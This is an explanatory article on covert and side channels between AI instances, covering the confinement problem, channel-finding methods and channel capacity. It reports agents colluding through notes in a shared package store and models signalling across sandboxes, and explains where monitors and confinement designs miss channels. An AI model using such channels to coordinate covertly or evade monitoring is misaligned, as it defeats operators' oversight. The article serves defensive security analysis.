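# Covert timing and side channels between AI instances

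## What covert channels and side channels are

A covert channel lets two cooperating parties pass information through something not meant for communication, against the rules of the system they run on. A side channel is an unintended leak, in which an observer learns something from the traces of another party's ordinary work, such as how long it takes. Computer security researchers have studied both since the early 1970s, mostly with human adversaries in mind, such as a spy who plants a program on a military computer or a cloud customer who shares a machine with a stranger.

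The same ideas now apply to AI systems. Companies run many copies of one AI model and often have reasons to keep them from talking to each other, for instance when a test is supposed to measure what a single copy can do alone. The copies still share processors, storage, the software that runs them and the people or programs that read their output, so they might be able to coordinate through these even when forbidden to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an actual case, in which AI agents that the company meant to isolate left one another notes in a shared store of software packages. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, counted about 1,200 agents doing so.

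### The confinement problem

In the founding text on covert channels, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Access controls can stop the service from reading data the customer did not hand over, but they cannot stop it from sending the program's owner the data it was given. Confinement means keeping a program from passing information to anyone who is not allowed to have it. Lampson noticed that confinement failures are worse than ordinary failures because a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a service that computes wrong answers leaves the answers themselves.

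Lampson listed ways a confined service can leak data, starting with the most direct. The service can store the data and return it when its owner calls. It can write a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted, or send a message through the operating system's messaging facility. It can also encode information in the bill, since the owner has to see it. Restricting the bill's format reduces that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take much more.

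The last two examples, which Lampson credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, are subtler. The first uses file locks. Many systems lock a file while one program has it open, so that another cannot change it at the same time. One program can therefore send a signal by locking the file, and another can receive it by checking the lock, even if neither writes to the file. The second uses system load. A program that changes its balance between computing and reading from disk changes the speed of everything else on the machine, which a second program can detect. Other users also affect the speed, so this signal is noisy and perhaps very slow. Even so, information theory supplies ways to send a message reliably however small the program's effects on performance are, "provided they are not zero", as Lampson put it.

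Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything kept by the operating system that the service can write and an outsider can read, including the files, the messages and the file lock. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, that also carry extra information. Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. Later writers widened the term "covert channel", which now includes storage channels.

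Lampson's simplest way to prevent leaks was total isolation, in which a confined service keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. This is sufficient, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because the operating system is also a program. A service that may not call it cannot read a disk, and even implicit calls, made when the machine moves memory about or divides up processor time, can leak information. Lampson therefore allowed calls to a supervisor that the customer trusts, and required that any untrusted program the service calls be confined too.

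For the remaining channels, legitimate and covert, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into them. He compared letting customers determine their own bills to using purchase orders, where the seller publishes terms from which the buyer can compute the price, and the seller can refuse the order. To enforce masking, the supervisor must make the program's effect on the machine match what the caller specified, by slowing the program down or by generating disk traffic that serves no other purpose. Lampson found this conceptually straightforward but thought it might take substantial computing resources. A less demanding alternative was to tolerate some leakage and enforce a cap on the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

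Lampson pointed out that the supervisor in this scheme can block only the channels its designers know about, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Telling the channels apart

All covert channels need a shared resource, which is anything that one party can affect and another can observe. In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value and the other reads it. For example, if someone fills a shared office disk, the next person who tries to save a file gets an error, and so learns something about a colleague whose files they have no right to open. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing operating system, gives essentially the same case as the classic example. One process fills a table that the whole system uses, and a process with lower clearance checks whether the table is full. *PerMIT* (2026),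 a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, addresses the same problem. It requires a store that reaches its quota to discard entries silently, because a visible error would reopen a channel that the design otherwise closes.

In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and the other measures it. Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, says that such a channel carries information by when something happens rather than what happens. Suppose two housemates share an internet connection, and one has told the other that a slow connection at nine o'clock means "come home". When one housemate slows the connection by downloading a file at nine, the delay conveys the message regardless of what the file contains.

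The same connection can also be a side channel. If the housemates have no agreement and one of them downloads films in the evening, the other can still tell from the slow connection that somebody is at home. The downloader isn't trying to signal this and may not want it known.

Steganography hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, such as a holiday photograph with colours altered too slightly for the eye to catch. The parties are allowed to exchange the photograph but not the message hidden in it, which makes steganography similar to Lampson's bill. Some writers therefore treat it as separate from covert channels.

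Storage and timing channels are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. A full disk may produce an error message on one system and a pause on another, while the software clears some space. Covert and side channels are easier to distinguish because the difference depends on the parties involved, not the mechanism. A side channel needs only an observer, while a covert channel also needs a willing sender and a shared convention for what counts as a signal, when to look for it, and what it means. *Exploiting Page Faults for Covert Communication* (2025) uses the field's usual names for the two roles in a covert channel, a "trojan" that alters the shared resource and a "spy" that detects the change.

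A willing sender can exaggerate its effect on a shared resource and repeat its message until it gets through, so a covert channel may carry far more than measurements of accidental leakage suggest. Careful programming protects only against side channels. A programmer can rewrite a password checker to take the same time for every guess, but a sender that is leaking information deliberately won't adopt such a fix. Defences against covert channels therefore have to sit in the shared resource or in whatever controls access to it.

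*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly, so it is usually not a bug. The office disk, for example, is supposed to report that it is full. Removing the channel therefore tends to mean giving up something useful, whereas users normally lose nothing when a security hole is repaired.

### Models, instances and sandboxes

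A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to calculate a likely continuation of any text. A serving system is the software that loads those numbers onto processors, runs the model on requests from many users and returns the results. An instance is the model running with its own context, meaning the text it has received and produced so far. Serving systems commonly run many instances from a single set of numbers in memory and process their requests together, so two instances with no text in common may run on the same chip at the same time. *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* (Downing, 2026) describes work in which two models on one serving system exchanged messages.

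An agent is an instance that acts through tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists typical tools: a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. The agent acts in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which limit what code a model can run and whether that code can affect the outside world.

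Sandboxes differ in how much they isolate the code inside them. A container hides other programs and files from its code but still uses the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), according to The Stack, a technology news site. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own kernel. Separate virtual machines therefore don't share a kernel's tables and locks, where many of the storage channels of Lampson's day would have been. They may still share a physical processor, and in an OpenAI test that Trent describes in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026), agents in separate virtual machines were told to exchange secrets and succeeded.

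The setting also includes a monitor, which is a person, program or model that inspects what an instance writes or does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats containment and monitoring as separate layers of protection, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring once the company's own staff use a model. The two layers can interact because a monitor that reads the output of many instances is another resource those instances share.

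The roles Lampson describes fit this setting fairly well, with the operator as the customer and an instance as the confined program. His remedies transfer less well. Total isolation would defeat the purpose of an agent by leaving it without tools. Masking is even less suitable, because a language model's main output is its answer, and an operator who could specify every word of that answer in advance would not need to ask for it.

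### What an instance can affect and observe

Whether an instance could take part in a channel depends on its ability to change something and its ability to notice a change. An instance that only reads and writes text is much better at one of these than the other.

*AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system that would let AI agents make only structured requests. According to the paper, even after the system removed every raw connection, an agent could still vary the timing of its calls, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a given call, and which of several acceptable summaries, phrasings or orderings it chooses. The paper acknowledges that no system can eliminate this variation completely. An instance without tools can still vary at least the length and wording of its output. It also affects the serving system's load, whether or not anything in its output is deliberate, because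 a long answer occupies the processors for longer than a short one.

A text-only instance can observe only what is in its context. The context doesn't record how long the previous word took to produce, and it includes the time only if somebody writes it in. One text-only instance can therefore affect the timing of a shared system in a way that another can't detect, although a person timing the system from outside might. But if one instance's text enters another's context, because the second is summarising or reviewing it, the second can observe every choice of wording in that text.

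Running code adds most to what an agent can observe. Code can time an operation and repeat the measurement until the noise averages out. It can also list files, check how much space is left, read error messages, and find out a fair amount about the hardware. The blogger pncnmnp printed the processor details visible inside ChatGPT's sandbox and got 56 entries, including a flag showing that the code was running in a virtual machine. Such details tell an agent what sort of machine it may be sharing, but they are not a channel in themselves because no other instance can change them.

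A designer can try to remove an agent's access to a clock. The interface in *PerMIT* returns neither the time nor a step count, and if an agent reads a clock through a tool, the system stores the reading with other tool output, separate from the state the design protects. The accompanying proofs do not cover delays that an outside party could observe.

### Communication and coordination

Communication means that information passes from one party to another, while coordination means that their actions fit together. Operators often want both. OpenAI, for example, trains and deploys systems in which agents delegate work and talk to each other through a dedicated tool. Collusion is coordination that the operators did not authorize, and it does not strictly require communication.

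Copies of one model can act alike even if an operator closes every channel between them. Two friends who lose each other in a large shop may both walk to the main entrance without exchanging a message, because each guesses what the other will do. Copies have far more in common than two friends, since they share the same training and often the same instructions. Two copies that review the same piece of software may therefore overlook the same flaw, and a copy that would let a certain kind of behaviour pass can reasonably expect another copy to do the same.

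Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a channel. To show that information passed, an investigator has to find that one instance's behaviour depends on something only the other could have known, which is why a good test gives the sender a newly invented secret. Because the instances are alike, they can coordinate without a channel on what both already know or would both conclude, but one needs a channel to learn the contents of a file that only the other has opened.

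Similarity between instances may also make a channel easier to set up. Human conspirators normally have to agree on a convention beforehand, over a link that a guard might watch. Two copies of a model might choose the same convention without communicating, because it would seem obvious to both. This is an inference from how the copies are made, and how often it holds in practice needs to be tested. Instances that leave each other notes in plain English, as in a shared package store, hardly need to agree on a convention, because they already share the language.

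## How covert channels are found

An analyst looking for covert channels has to identify the shared resources that could carry them. Early analysts mostly did this by thinking up examples, which gave little assurance that they had found everything. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a systematic search that works on a plain-English description of a system as well as on its code. Later methods fill gaps in Kemmerer's, but all of them depend on the analyst knowing what the parties share.

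### The shared resource matrix

The analyst first lists every resource that more than one process (a running program) can affect or observe. The analyst then breaks each resource into attributes, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, because two processes may see different attributes of the same file. These attributes form the rows of a table, and the system's operations, such as opening or locking a file, form the columns. In each cell the analyst writes R if the operation reads the attribute, M if it modifies the attribute, or both.

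An operation can read an attribute without displaying it. For example, a program that saves a file only if the disk has room reads the amount of free space, even if it never reports that amount, because its next action depends on it.

Operations can also read attributes indirectly. In Kemmerer's example, logging in reads the password file and then updates a record of the active user. A second operation reads only that record, but since the login read the password file before updating it, the analyst marks the second operation as reading the password file too. The mark indicates a possible leak that somebody should check. The analyst keeps adding indirect marks until no new ones appear.

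Only rows with both an R and an M can hold a channel. For each of these rows, the analyst asks which processes could modify and which could read. Often the combination is harmless, because the two processes may already have permission to communicate, the reader may learn nothing useful, or the sender and receiver may be the same process. Any other combination is a potential channel.

Kemmerer gives four conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They also need some way to start communicating and keep their steps in order, which may itself be a slower covert channel. The analyst can use the matrix to discard any attribute that fails any of the first three conditions. For the fourth, the analyst has to think of a workable scenario, which Kemmerer says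 takes "imagination and insight".

A timing channel also needs an attribute that the sender and receiver can both access, and a way to start them and keep their actions in order. Two programs that share a processor always have one such attribute, the processor's response time. The sender must be able to vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute, and both need a time reference such as a clock. Without one, a receiver can't tell a slow response from a fast one, so an AI instance that only reads text makes a poor receiver.

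Analysts applied the method to the design of a secure network front end, a machine that handles network traffic for other computers, and found several storage and timing channels. The fastest could carry 5,000 bits per second and a typical one 20, though Kemmerer notes that interference from other programs would make the real rates much lower. The designers then changed the front end to block or slow the channels.

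### A worked example

Take the shared office disk again, and suppose that its two users, Ann and Ben, may open only their own files. The disk offers three operations. Saving stores a file if there is room, and puts up a "disk full" notice if the file takes the last of the space. Reading opens a file that the user saved earlier. Checking tells the user whether the notice is up. The matrix looks like this, with indirect readings in brackets:

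| Attribute | Save a file | Read a file | Check the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | M | R | |
| Free space | R, M | (R) | (R) |
| "Disk full" notice | M | | R |

Saving a file measures free disk space and puts up the notice, so checking the notice indirectly reveals something about that space. Reading the file back does too, because the file exists only if the disk had room for it.

All three rows contain both letters. The file contents are harmless because Ann and Ben can each read only what they saved themselves. But if Ann fills the disk, Ben's next save fails, and the notice gives him an easier way to learn that the disk is full. The free space and the notice could each serve as a storage channel. The matrix shows that removing the notice would not be enough, because the free space would still connect them. Giving each of them a fixed share of the disk and a separate notice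 would break both connections.

A University of Texas lecture, *Detecting Covert Channels*, teaches the method with a similar table, whose rows are a file's existence, size and security level. The lecture says the matrix works for storage channels but not timing channels, although Kemmerer intended it for both. Kemmerer's own timing example suggests why people disagree. In it, programs take turns on a processor, and a program can end its turn early. The matrix identified the relevant attribute, which program is currently running, but a program that reads this attribute can learn only that it is the one running. Kemmerer found the channel only when he asked how long a program had waited since its last turn. An analyst can use the matrix to decide where to look for a timing channel, but still has to think of measuring the delay.

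### Sequences of operations

*Covert Flow Trees* (Porras and Kemmerer, 1991) introduced a tree-shaped diagram for storage channels that shows the order in which operations have to happen, which a matrix doesn't show. The journal version, *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991), describes each path through the tree as a sequence of operations that passes information from attribute to attribute until a listening process detects it. On the office disk, one such sequence would be that Ann saves a large file, the notice goes up, and Ben checks it. The tree does some of the work that the matrix leaves to the analyst, and each path gives a tester something specific to try.

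### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what it means for no information to flow, rather than listing the ways it might. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To state this precisely, they described a system as a machine that is always in some state. Commands from users change the state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after that sequence, and let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *G′* if

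out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

Suppose Ann fills the office disk and Ben then checks the notice. Ben sees that the disk is full. If we delete Ann's command, Ben sees that there is space. The two results differ, so Ann interferes with Ben.

One such sequence is enough to prove interference, but proving noninterference means covering every possible sequence, including those in which the effect appears much later. Goguen and Meseguer made this manageable in 1984 with the unwinding theorem. The guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government manuals on computer security, explains the theorem using equivalent states. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Ben if he can't tell them apart, now or after any further commands. Ann does not interfere with Ben if and only if each of her commands, run from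 any state, leaves the machine in a state that is equivalent for Ben to the one before it. The analyst can therefore check commands one at a time and ignore the machine's history.

A completed noninterference proof rules out every channel within the model, whereas a matrix lists possible channels. Noninterference also avoids many false alarms. Goguen and Meseguer complained that tracing possible flows leaves the analyst with many cases that cannot occur, and figures in *The Rainbow Books* support this. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system built by Honeywell, a flow-tracing tool reported 68 possible violations, of which 14 were covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

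Proving noninterference is laborious. The guide warned that doing it by hand might be impractical for large systems, and no automated tools could handle them at the time. It recommended the method for showing that separate processes are isolated, but described it as less suitable for an operating system's kernel, where many operations share many variables. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) tried both noninterference and the matrix on the high-level design of another Honeywell system, the Secure Ada Target. They compared the two methods' strengths and weaknesses, then drew up criteria for an ideal tool.

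### Source-code analysis

An analysis of a design document can miss whatever the document leaves out. Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran therefore developed a method in 1990 that works on the operating system's source code. As *The Rainbow Books* describes it, the analyst first works out which internal variables each operation can change or reveal, including variables with more than one name in the code. The analyst then traces how information flows between the variables, and applies the security rules only after establishing which users can reach which variable. Applying them earlier would produce false alarms, because many internal variables have no fixed security level. The method also finds the exact places in the code where a designer could add a delay or a log entry.

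The guide describes a comparison in which analysts built a matrix for three internal variables of Xenix, a version of Unix, using only its reference manuals. An automated tool then analysed the source code of Secure Xenix for the same variables. The manuals had omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Formal specifications have gaps too. A significant amount of SCOMP's code, including code for debugging, auditing and measuring performance, had no counterpart in its specification. The developers considered this code irrelevant to security, but it may still contain variables that can carry a signal.

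Reading code to find covert channels is slow, and doing it by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. It also turns up paths that no program can follow. For example, Unix's read and write operations share an internal routine, but some flows in that routine occur only during writing, so a process that is reading can't use them. An analyst therefore has to look for a realistic scenario for each potential channel. According to the guide, this is not a heavy burden, since there are usually far fewer potential channels than flows to start with. *Formal methods and automated tool for timing-channel identification in tcb source code* (He and Gligor, 1992) extended the automated approach to timing channels.

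### Resources missing from the model

A shared resource matrix omits any resource the analyst didn't list, and a noninterference proof covers only the outputs its author defined. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that users get information from the system only through the output function, but acknowledged that users could presumably get information in other ways, which they did not try to describe. If the defined outputs include the text on a user's screen but not how long it took to appear, a system can satisfy noninterference and still have a timing channel.

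A processor cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program changes the cache's contents just by using ordinary memory, without calling the operating system. An analyst whose matrix has operating system calls as its columns will therefore have no column for this, and probably no row for the cache either. Reading the operating system's source code doesn't help much. *The Rainbow Books* says that source-code analysis can potentially find all storage channels "except those caused by hardware".

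Kemmerer warned early on that an instruction can alter a hardware register or the system's memory tables as a side effect, and he told analysts to include such changes. However, his method assumed a single processor running one process at a time, so it did not consider two programs competing for a resource at the same moment. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* describes a case where two programs run on separate processors that share a connection to memory, and heavy traffic from one delays the other. Adding a cache to each processor reduces the competition but doesn't eliminate the channel.

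The guide concluded that a complete analysis has to include the hardware. But at the lowest security level that required any search for covert channels, US evaluation criteria did not make developers search source code or hardware specifications, and the guide reported that people had done little practical work on either. As a result, many analysts stopped at the operating system and missed hardware channels, although the basic methods did not require them to stop there.

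Including the hardware makes the list of rows very long. On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, one contributor recalls a demonstration in which text typed into one process appeared, with a few errors, in another. The demonstration used page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not currently in memory. A colleague pointed out that demand for the processor or the loading of a disk cache would also have worked. The contributor concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If so, a complete matrix would need a row for every part of the machine whose behavior depends on how it is used.

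### Searching hardware by experiment

When a model of a system is incomplete, one alternative is to test the system itself. *AMuLeT* (2025) surveys tools that do this for processors. Covert Shotgun and ABSynthe automatically test finished chips for covert channels that arise when programs compete for parts of the processor. Osiris searches for new side channels by fuzzing, which means trying large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Tools like these can find a leak in a component that the manufacturer never documented, because they look for measurable effects and don't need to explain them first. But they find only the leaks that their tests trigger, so finding none is weak evidence that a chip is safe.

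Leaks are also hard to repair in a finished chip, so it helps to search for them earlier. WhisperFuzz looks for timing leaks in a processor's register-transfer-level design, the detailed circuit description that engineers write before manufacture. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests designs against leakage contracts, which specify what a processor may reveal about the programs it runs. *DejaVuzz* (2025) combines fuzzing with information-flow tracking to look for bugs in transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions based on a prediction and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. AMuLeT tests simulations of defences against such leaks even earlier, before a circuit description exists.

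Other tools in *AMuLeT's* survey supply proofs. UPEC proves that a circuit description has no leaks from transient instructions, and LeaVe proves whether a design satisfies its leakage contract. These proofs are much stronger than a clean test result, but they are limited in the same way as a noninterference proof. A proof about a processor's design doesn't cover the memory or the accelerator next to it, and a contract covers only the observations its author thought to include.

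AI systems have started to do some of this work. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes several AI agents that investigate processors based on RISC-V, an open processor standard. The agents treat the chip as a black box and run experiments to identify properties that matter for security. The paper also mentions SCAgent, which uses a language model to help analyse side channels in operating systems. Such tools might make thorough searches practical that once took years of skilled labour. The same ability could help an agent discover which resources it shares with its neighbours.

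### Applying the methods to AI agents

Some recent designs for AI agents use noninterference directly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) considers an agent that runs alongside a system it must not alter. It compares runs that include the agent with reference runs that leave out the agent's steps, much as Goguen and Meseguer delete one group's commands. It then shows, one step at a time, that the agent cannot change the protected system while a routine is running. The model includes outside services and the passage of time, which many older models left out. But it covers one agent and one protected system, so it doesn't establish whether two agents could signal to each other.

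*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for a small programming language for writing agents. Each value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything the program computes from it inherits the label. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the theorem compares the probabilities of different outcomes. The proofs are written in Lean, so a computer checks every step, and they apply to the actual program that calls the model.

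Garby and colleagues were responding partly to weaknesses in CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks labels. CaMeL labelled a variable as secret only when a program changed it, so an unchanged variable could reveal the result of a secret test. An analyst using Kemmerer's method would have caught this, because the method treats any value that decides a program's path as one that the program reads. A second leak came from an ordinary loop that reran the tracked program after a failure. Garby and colleagues note that a guarantee based on label tracking "holds only where the tracking reaches". The loop was outside the tracking, so CaMeL put no limit on how much repeated attempts could leak.

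Their own theorem deliberately excludes what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that the language model mixes everything together, so a conversation takes on the labels of all the messages sent to the model. This is safe but imprecise, because a harmless answer counts as secret if anything earlier in the conversation was. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through a language model an open challenge. An agent written in the new language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in a simulated banking test, but the attackers were trying to plant instructions in the agent's data, so the test provides little evidence about covert channels.

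Designs that confine agents can also overlook shared resources. *Kairos* (2026) passes everything an agent sends out through a monitor. Its guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, but they assume that the monitored channels, such as files and network connections, are the only ones to the outside. An agent that can slow down another program on the same processor has a channel that the monitor does not cover. *Kairos* also treats the connection to the company that runs the model as internal, and assumes that the company does not collude with an attacker. But even an honest company may run many agents on the same servers, so *Kairos* leaves out one of the resources most likely to connect them. The paper mentions the option of running the model inside the isolated environment, which would avoid this problem if no other agent used that copy of the model.

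*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) studies leaks of private information among cooperating agents and lists seven channels, a list it calls complete for its threat model. The channels are the final answer, messages between agents, what an agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and any files or other products. All seven carry content, and none depends on timing or competition for hardware. That scope is sensible for studying how private details spread through ordinary work, but the seven channels would make a poor set of rows in Kemmerer's matrix for anyone looking for deliberate signals. *AgenticOS*, which does count timing, aims to reduce its remaining channels to slow ones that engineers can model and monitor. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which concerns what agents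 send out, cites Kemmerer's matrix.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, doubts that any search for covert channels can be exhaustive once the agents are capable enough. Unlike an ordinary program, which engineers write to a specification, a trained agent behaves in ways that no specification fully describes. Outsiders generally can't predict the conventions that such agents learn. Even if people can verify the code an agent writes, that code is only part of what the agent does.

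This argument seems stronger for what agents write, where any choice of words might be a signal, than for the machines they run on. An analyst using a matrix assumes the worst about the sender, so they only need to work out what an agent's sandbox lets it change and observe, not predict how the agent will behave. The package store in which OpenAI's agents left each other notes would have had both an R and an M in its row if the analyst had realised that the agents could write to it.

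## How much a channel can carry

An analyst who has found a channel still has to work out how fast it can carry information, because a slow one may not be worth removing. The mathematics for this comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which predates the study of covert channels and was written with telegraphs and telephones in mind. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected Shannon's theory to the models of information flow that security researchers were using.

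### Bits and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One bit distinguishes two possible messages, two bits distinguish four, and *n* bits distinguish 2^*n*. A sender who chooses among *M* equally likely messages conveys log₂ *M* bits, where log₂ *M* is the exponent to which 2 must be raised to get *M*. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols. Since 32 is 2^5, each symbol carries five bits, and a teletype that sends ten symbols a second has a capacity of 50 bits per second.

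Shannon defined the capacity of an error-free channel by counting messages. If N(*T*) different messages fit into a time *T*, sending one of them conveys up to log₂ N(*T*) bits, a rate of log₂ N(*T*) / *T*. The capacity *C* is the value this rate approaches as *T* grows.

Older security manuals, including *The Rainbow Books*, call this quantity "bandwidth". In *Covert Channels* (1994), Moskowitz and Kang objected to the term because communications engineers use it for a separate property of a signal, which helps determine capacity.

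### Signals that take different times

The signals in a timing channel are delays, so some take longer to send than others, unlike teletype symbols, which all take the same time. *Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) gives the example of a chess program on a shared computer that responds in 1 millisecond when one person is playing and in 2 milliseconds when more are. By joining or staying away, one user can therefore choose which delay another sees. We assume for now that nobody else plays.

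Let N(*t*) be the number of messages that last exactly *t* milliseconds. Every message ends in either a short signal or a long one. If it ends in a short signal, the rest of the message lasts *t* − 1 milliseconds, and if it ends in a long one, the rest lasts *t* − 2. So

N(*t*) = N(*t* − 1) + N(*t* − 2).

One possible message lasts 1 millisecond and two last 2 milliseconds. For each further millisecond of length, the count continues 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. At 10 milliseconds there are 89 possible messages, so sending one conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits. That is about 0.65 bits per millisecond, and the rate rises slowly as messages get longer.

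To find where it stops, take any set of signals with durations *t*₁, *t*₂, up to *t*ₖ. The same argument gives

N(*t*) = N(*t* − *t*₁) + N(*t* − *t*₂) + … + N(*t* − *t*ₖ).

For long messages, N(*t*) grows by a roughly constant factor *X* every millisecond, so it behaves like *X*^*t*. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by *X*^*t* gives

*X*^(−*t*₁) + *X*^(−*t*₂) + … + *X*^(−*t*ₖ) = 1.

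The capacity is log₂ *X*, so *X* is 2^*C*, and the equation becomes

2^(−*C* *t*₁) + 2^(−*C* *t*₂) + … + 2^(−*C* *t*ₖ) = 1.

Shannon's derivation has a small gap, because N(*t*) doesn't always grow smoothly. With signals of 2 and 4 milliseconds, for instance, no message lasts an odd number of milliseconds. Moskowitz and Miller proved that the formula still holds in such cases.

If *x* stands for 2^(−*C*), the equation for the chess program is *x* + *x*² = 1. The positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, so *C* is about 0.694 bits per millisecond, or 694 bits per second. If the two delays were 10 and 20 milliseconds, every message would take ten times as long and the capacity would fall to about 69 bits per second.

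A sender who can produce more than two delays can send information faster. Moskowitz and Miller looked at a database in which one user could delay another's update so that it took five steps instead of four. If each step takes a millisecond, the formula gives 223 bits per second. If the sender can add any whole number of steps, the limit rises to 465. An analyst who considered only the two shortest delays would miss about half of the capacity.

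The precision of the receiver's clock also limits how much a timing channel can carry. Moskowitz and Miller proved that a noiseless timing channel carries less than one bit per tick, where a tick is the unit in which the receiver measures time. An agent that could time events only to the nearest second would therefore receive less than one bit per second through such a channel, however many delays the sender could produce.

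### Noise

On a real machine other programs also cause delays, and the receiver misreads some signals. To allow for this, Shannon measured uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. If a signal *X* takes its possible values with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(*X*) = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero because nobody learns anything from tossing it.

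Now let *Y* be what the receiver observes, and let H(*X*|*Y*) be the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, after the receiver has seen *Y*. The mutual information is the amount by which the observation reduces the uncertainty:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*).

The capacity of a noisy channel, in bits per signal, is the largest mutual information that the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each signal. When signals take different amounts of time, the sender has to maximise the mutual information divided by the average time per signal.

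The simplest case has two signals of equal length, each of which the receiver misreads with probability *p*. The sender does best by using them equally often, so H(*X*) is one bit. Once the receiver has seen a signal, it knows that its reading is wrong with probability *p*, which leaves an uncertainty of

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The capacity is therefore 1 − H(*p*) bits per signal. The last column here assumes signals of 10 milliseconds, or 100 a second:

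| Signals misread | Bits per signal | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 92 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

An error rate of 1% reduces the capacity by 8% because, as Shannon explained, the receiver doesn't know which signals are wrong and needs more information to find out. At an error rate of 50%, the channel carries no information, since the receiver gets half of the signals right but could do equally well by tossing a coin.

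Shannon proved that at any rate below a channel's capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes, so the sender doesn't have to keep slowing down to remove more of them. Above the capacity, some errors are unavoidable. Noise lowers the capacity, but not to zero unless it hides the signal completely. Even with 40% of signals misread, the channel in the table could carry a 128-bit encryption key in about 44 seconds.

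Noise often affects one signal more than the other. If strangers can also play chess, they might have caused a slow response, but a fast response means that nobody else is playing. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) worked out the capacity of a channel where one signal is noisy and the two take different amounts of time. They found that this kind of channel underlies a large class of covert channels.

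Whether other users count as noise depends on what the receiver knows about them. Millen's example works like a light switch that Ann and a stranger can each flip, while Ben sees only whether the light is on. If Ben knows how many times the stranger flipped it, he can work out whether Ann flipped it an odd or even number of times, so he gets one bit per look. If the stranger's total is equally likely to be odd or even, and Ben doesn't know which, he learns nothing. Between these extremes, the capacity is 1 − H(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the stranger's total is even.

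In all these cases Ann interferes with Ben by Goguen and Meseguer's definition, because deleting her commands can change what he sees. Millen proved that noninterference guarantees zero capacity if the users act independently, but the light switch shows that zero capacity does not guarantee noninterference. Noninterference in effect assumes that an attacker may know or control what everyone else does. That assumption may be reasonable for AI agents, because while a hundred unrelated programs on a machine would make a lot of noise, a hundred copies of one model might behave predictably enough for another copy to account for their effects.

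Millen also warned against confusing bits per look with bits per second. If Ben looks too often, Ann has usually done nothing since his last look, and if he looks very rarely, he gets at most one bit after each long wait.

### Shared queues

Many of the things AI instances share are queues, in which jobs wait for a processor, a disk or a network link. A job's departure time depends partly on its arrival time, so anyone who watches jobs leave can learn something about when they arrived. Random variation in how long each job takes makes this information less precise.

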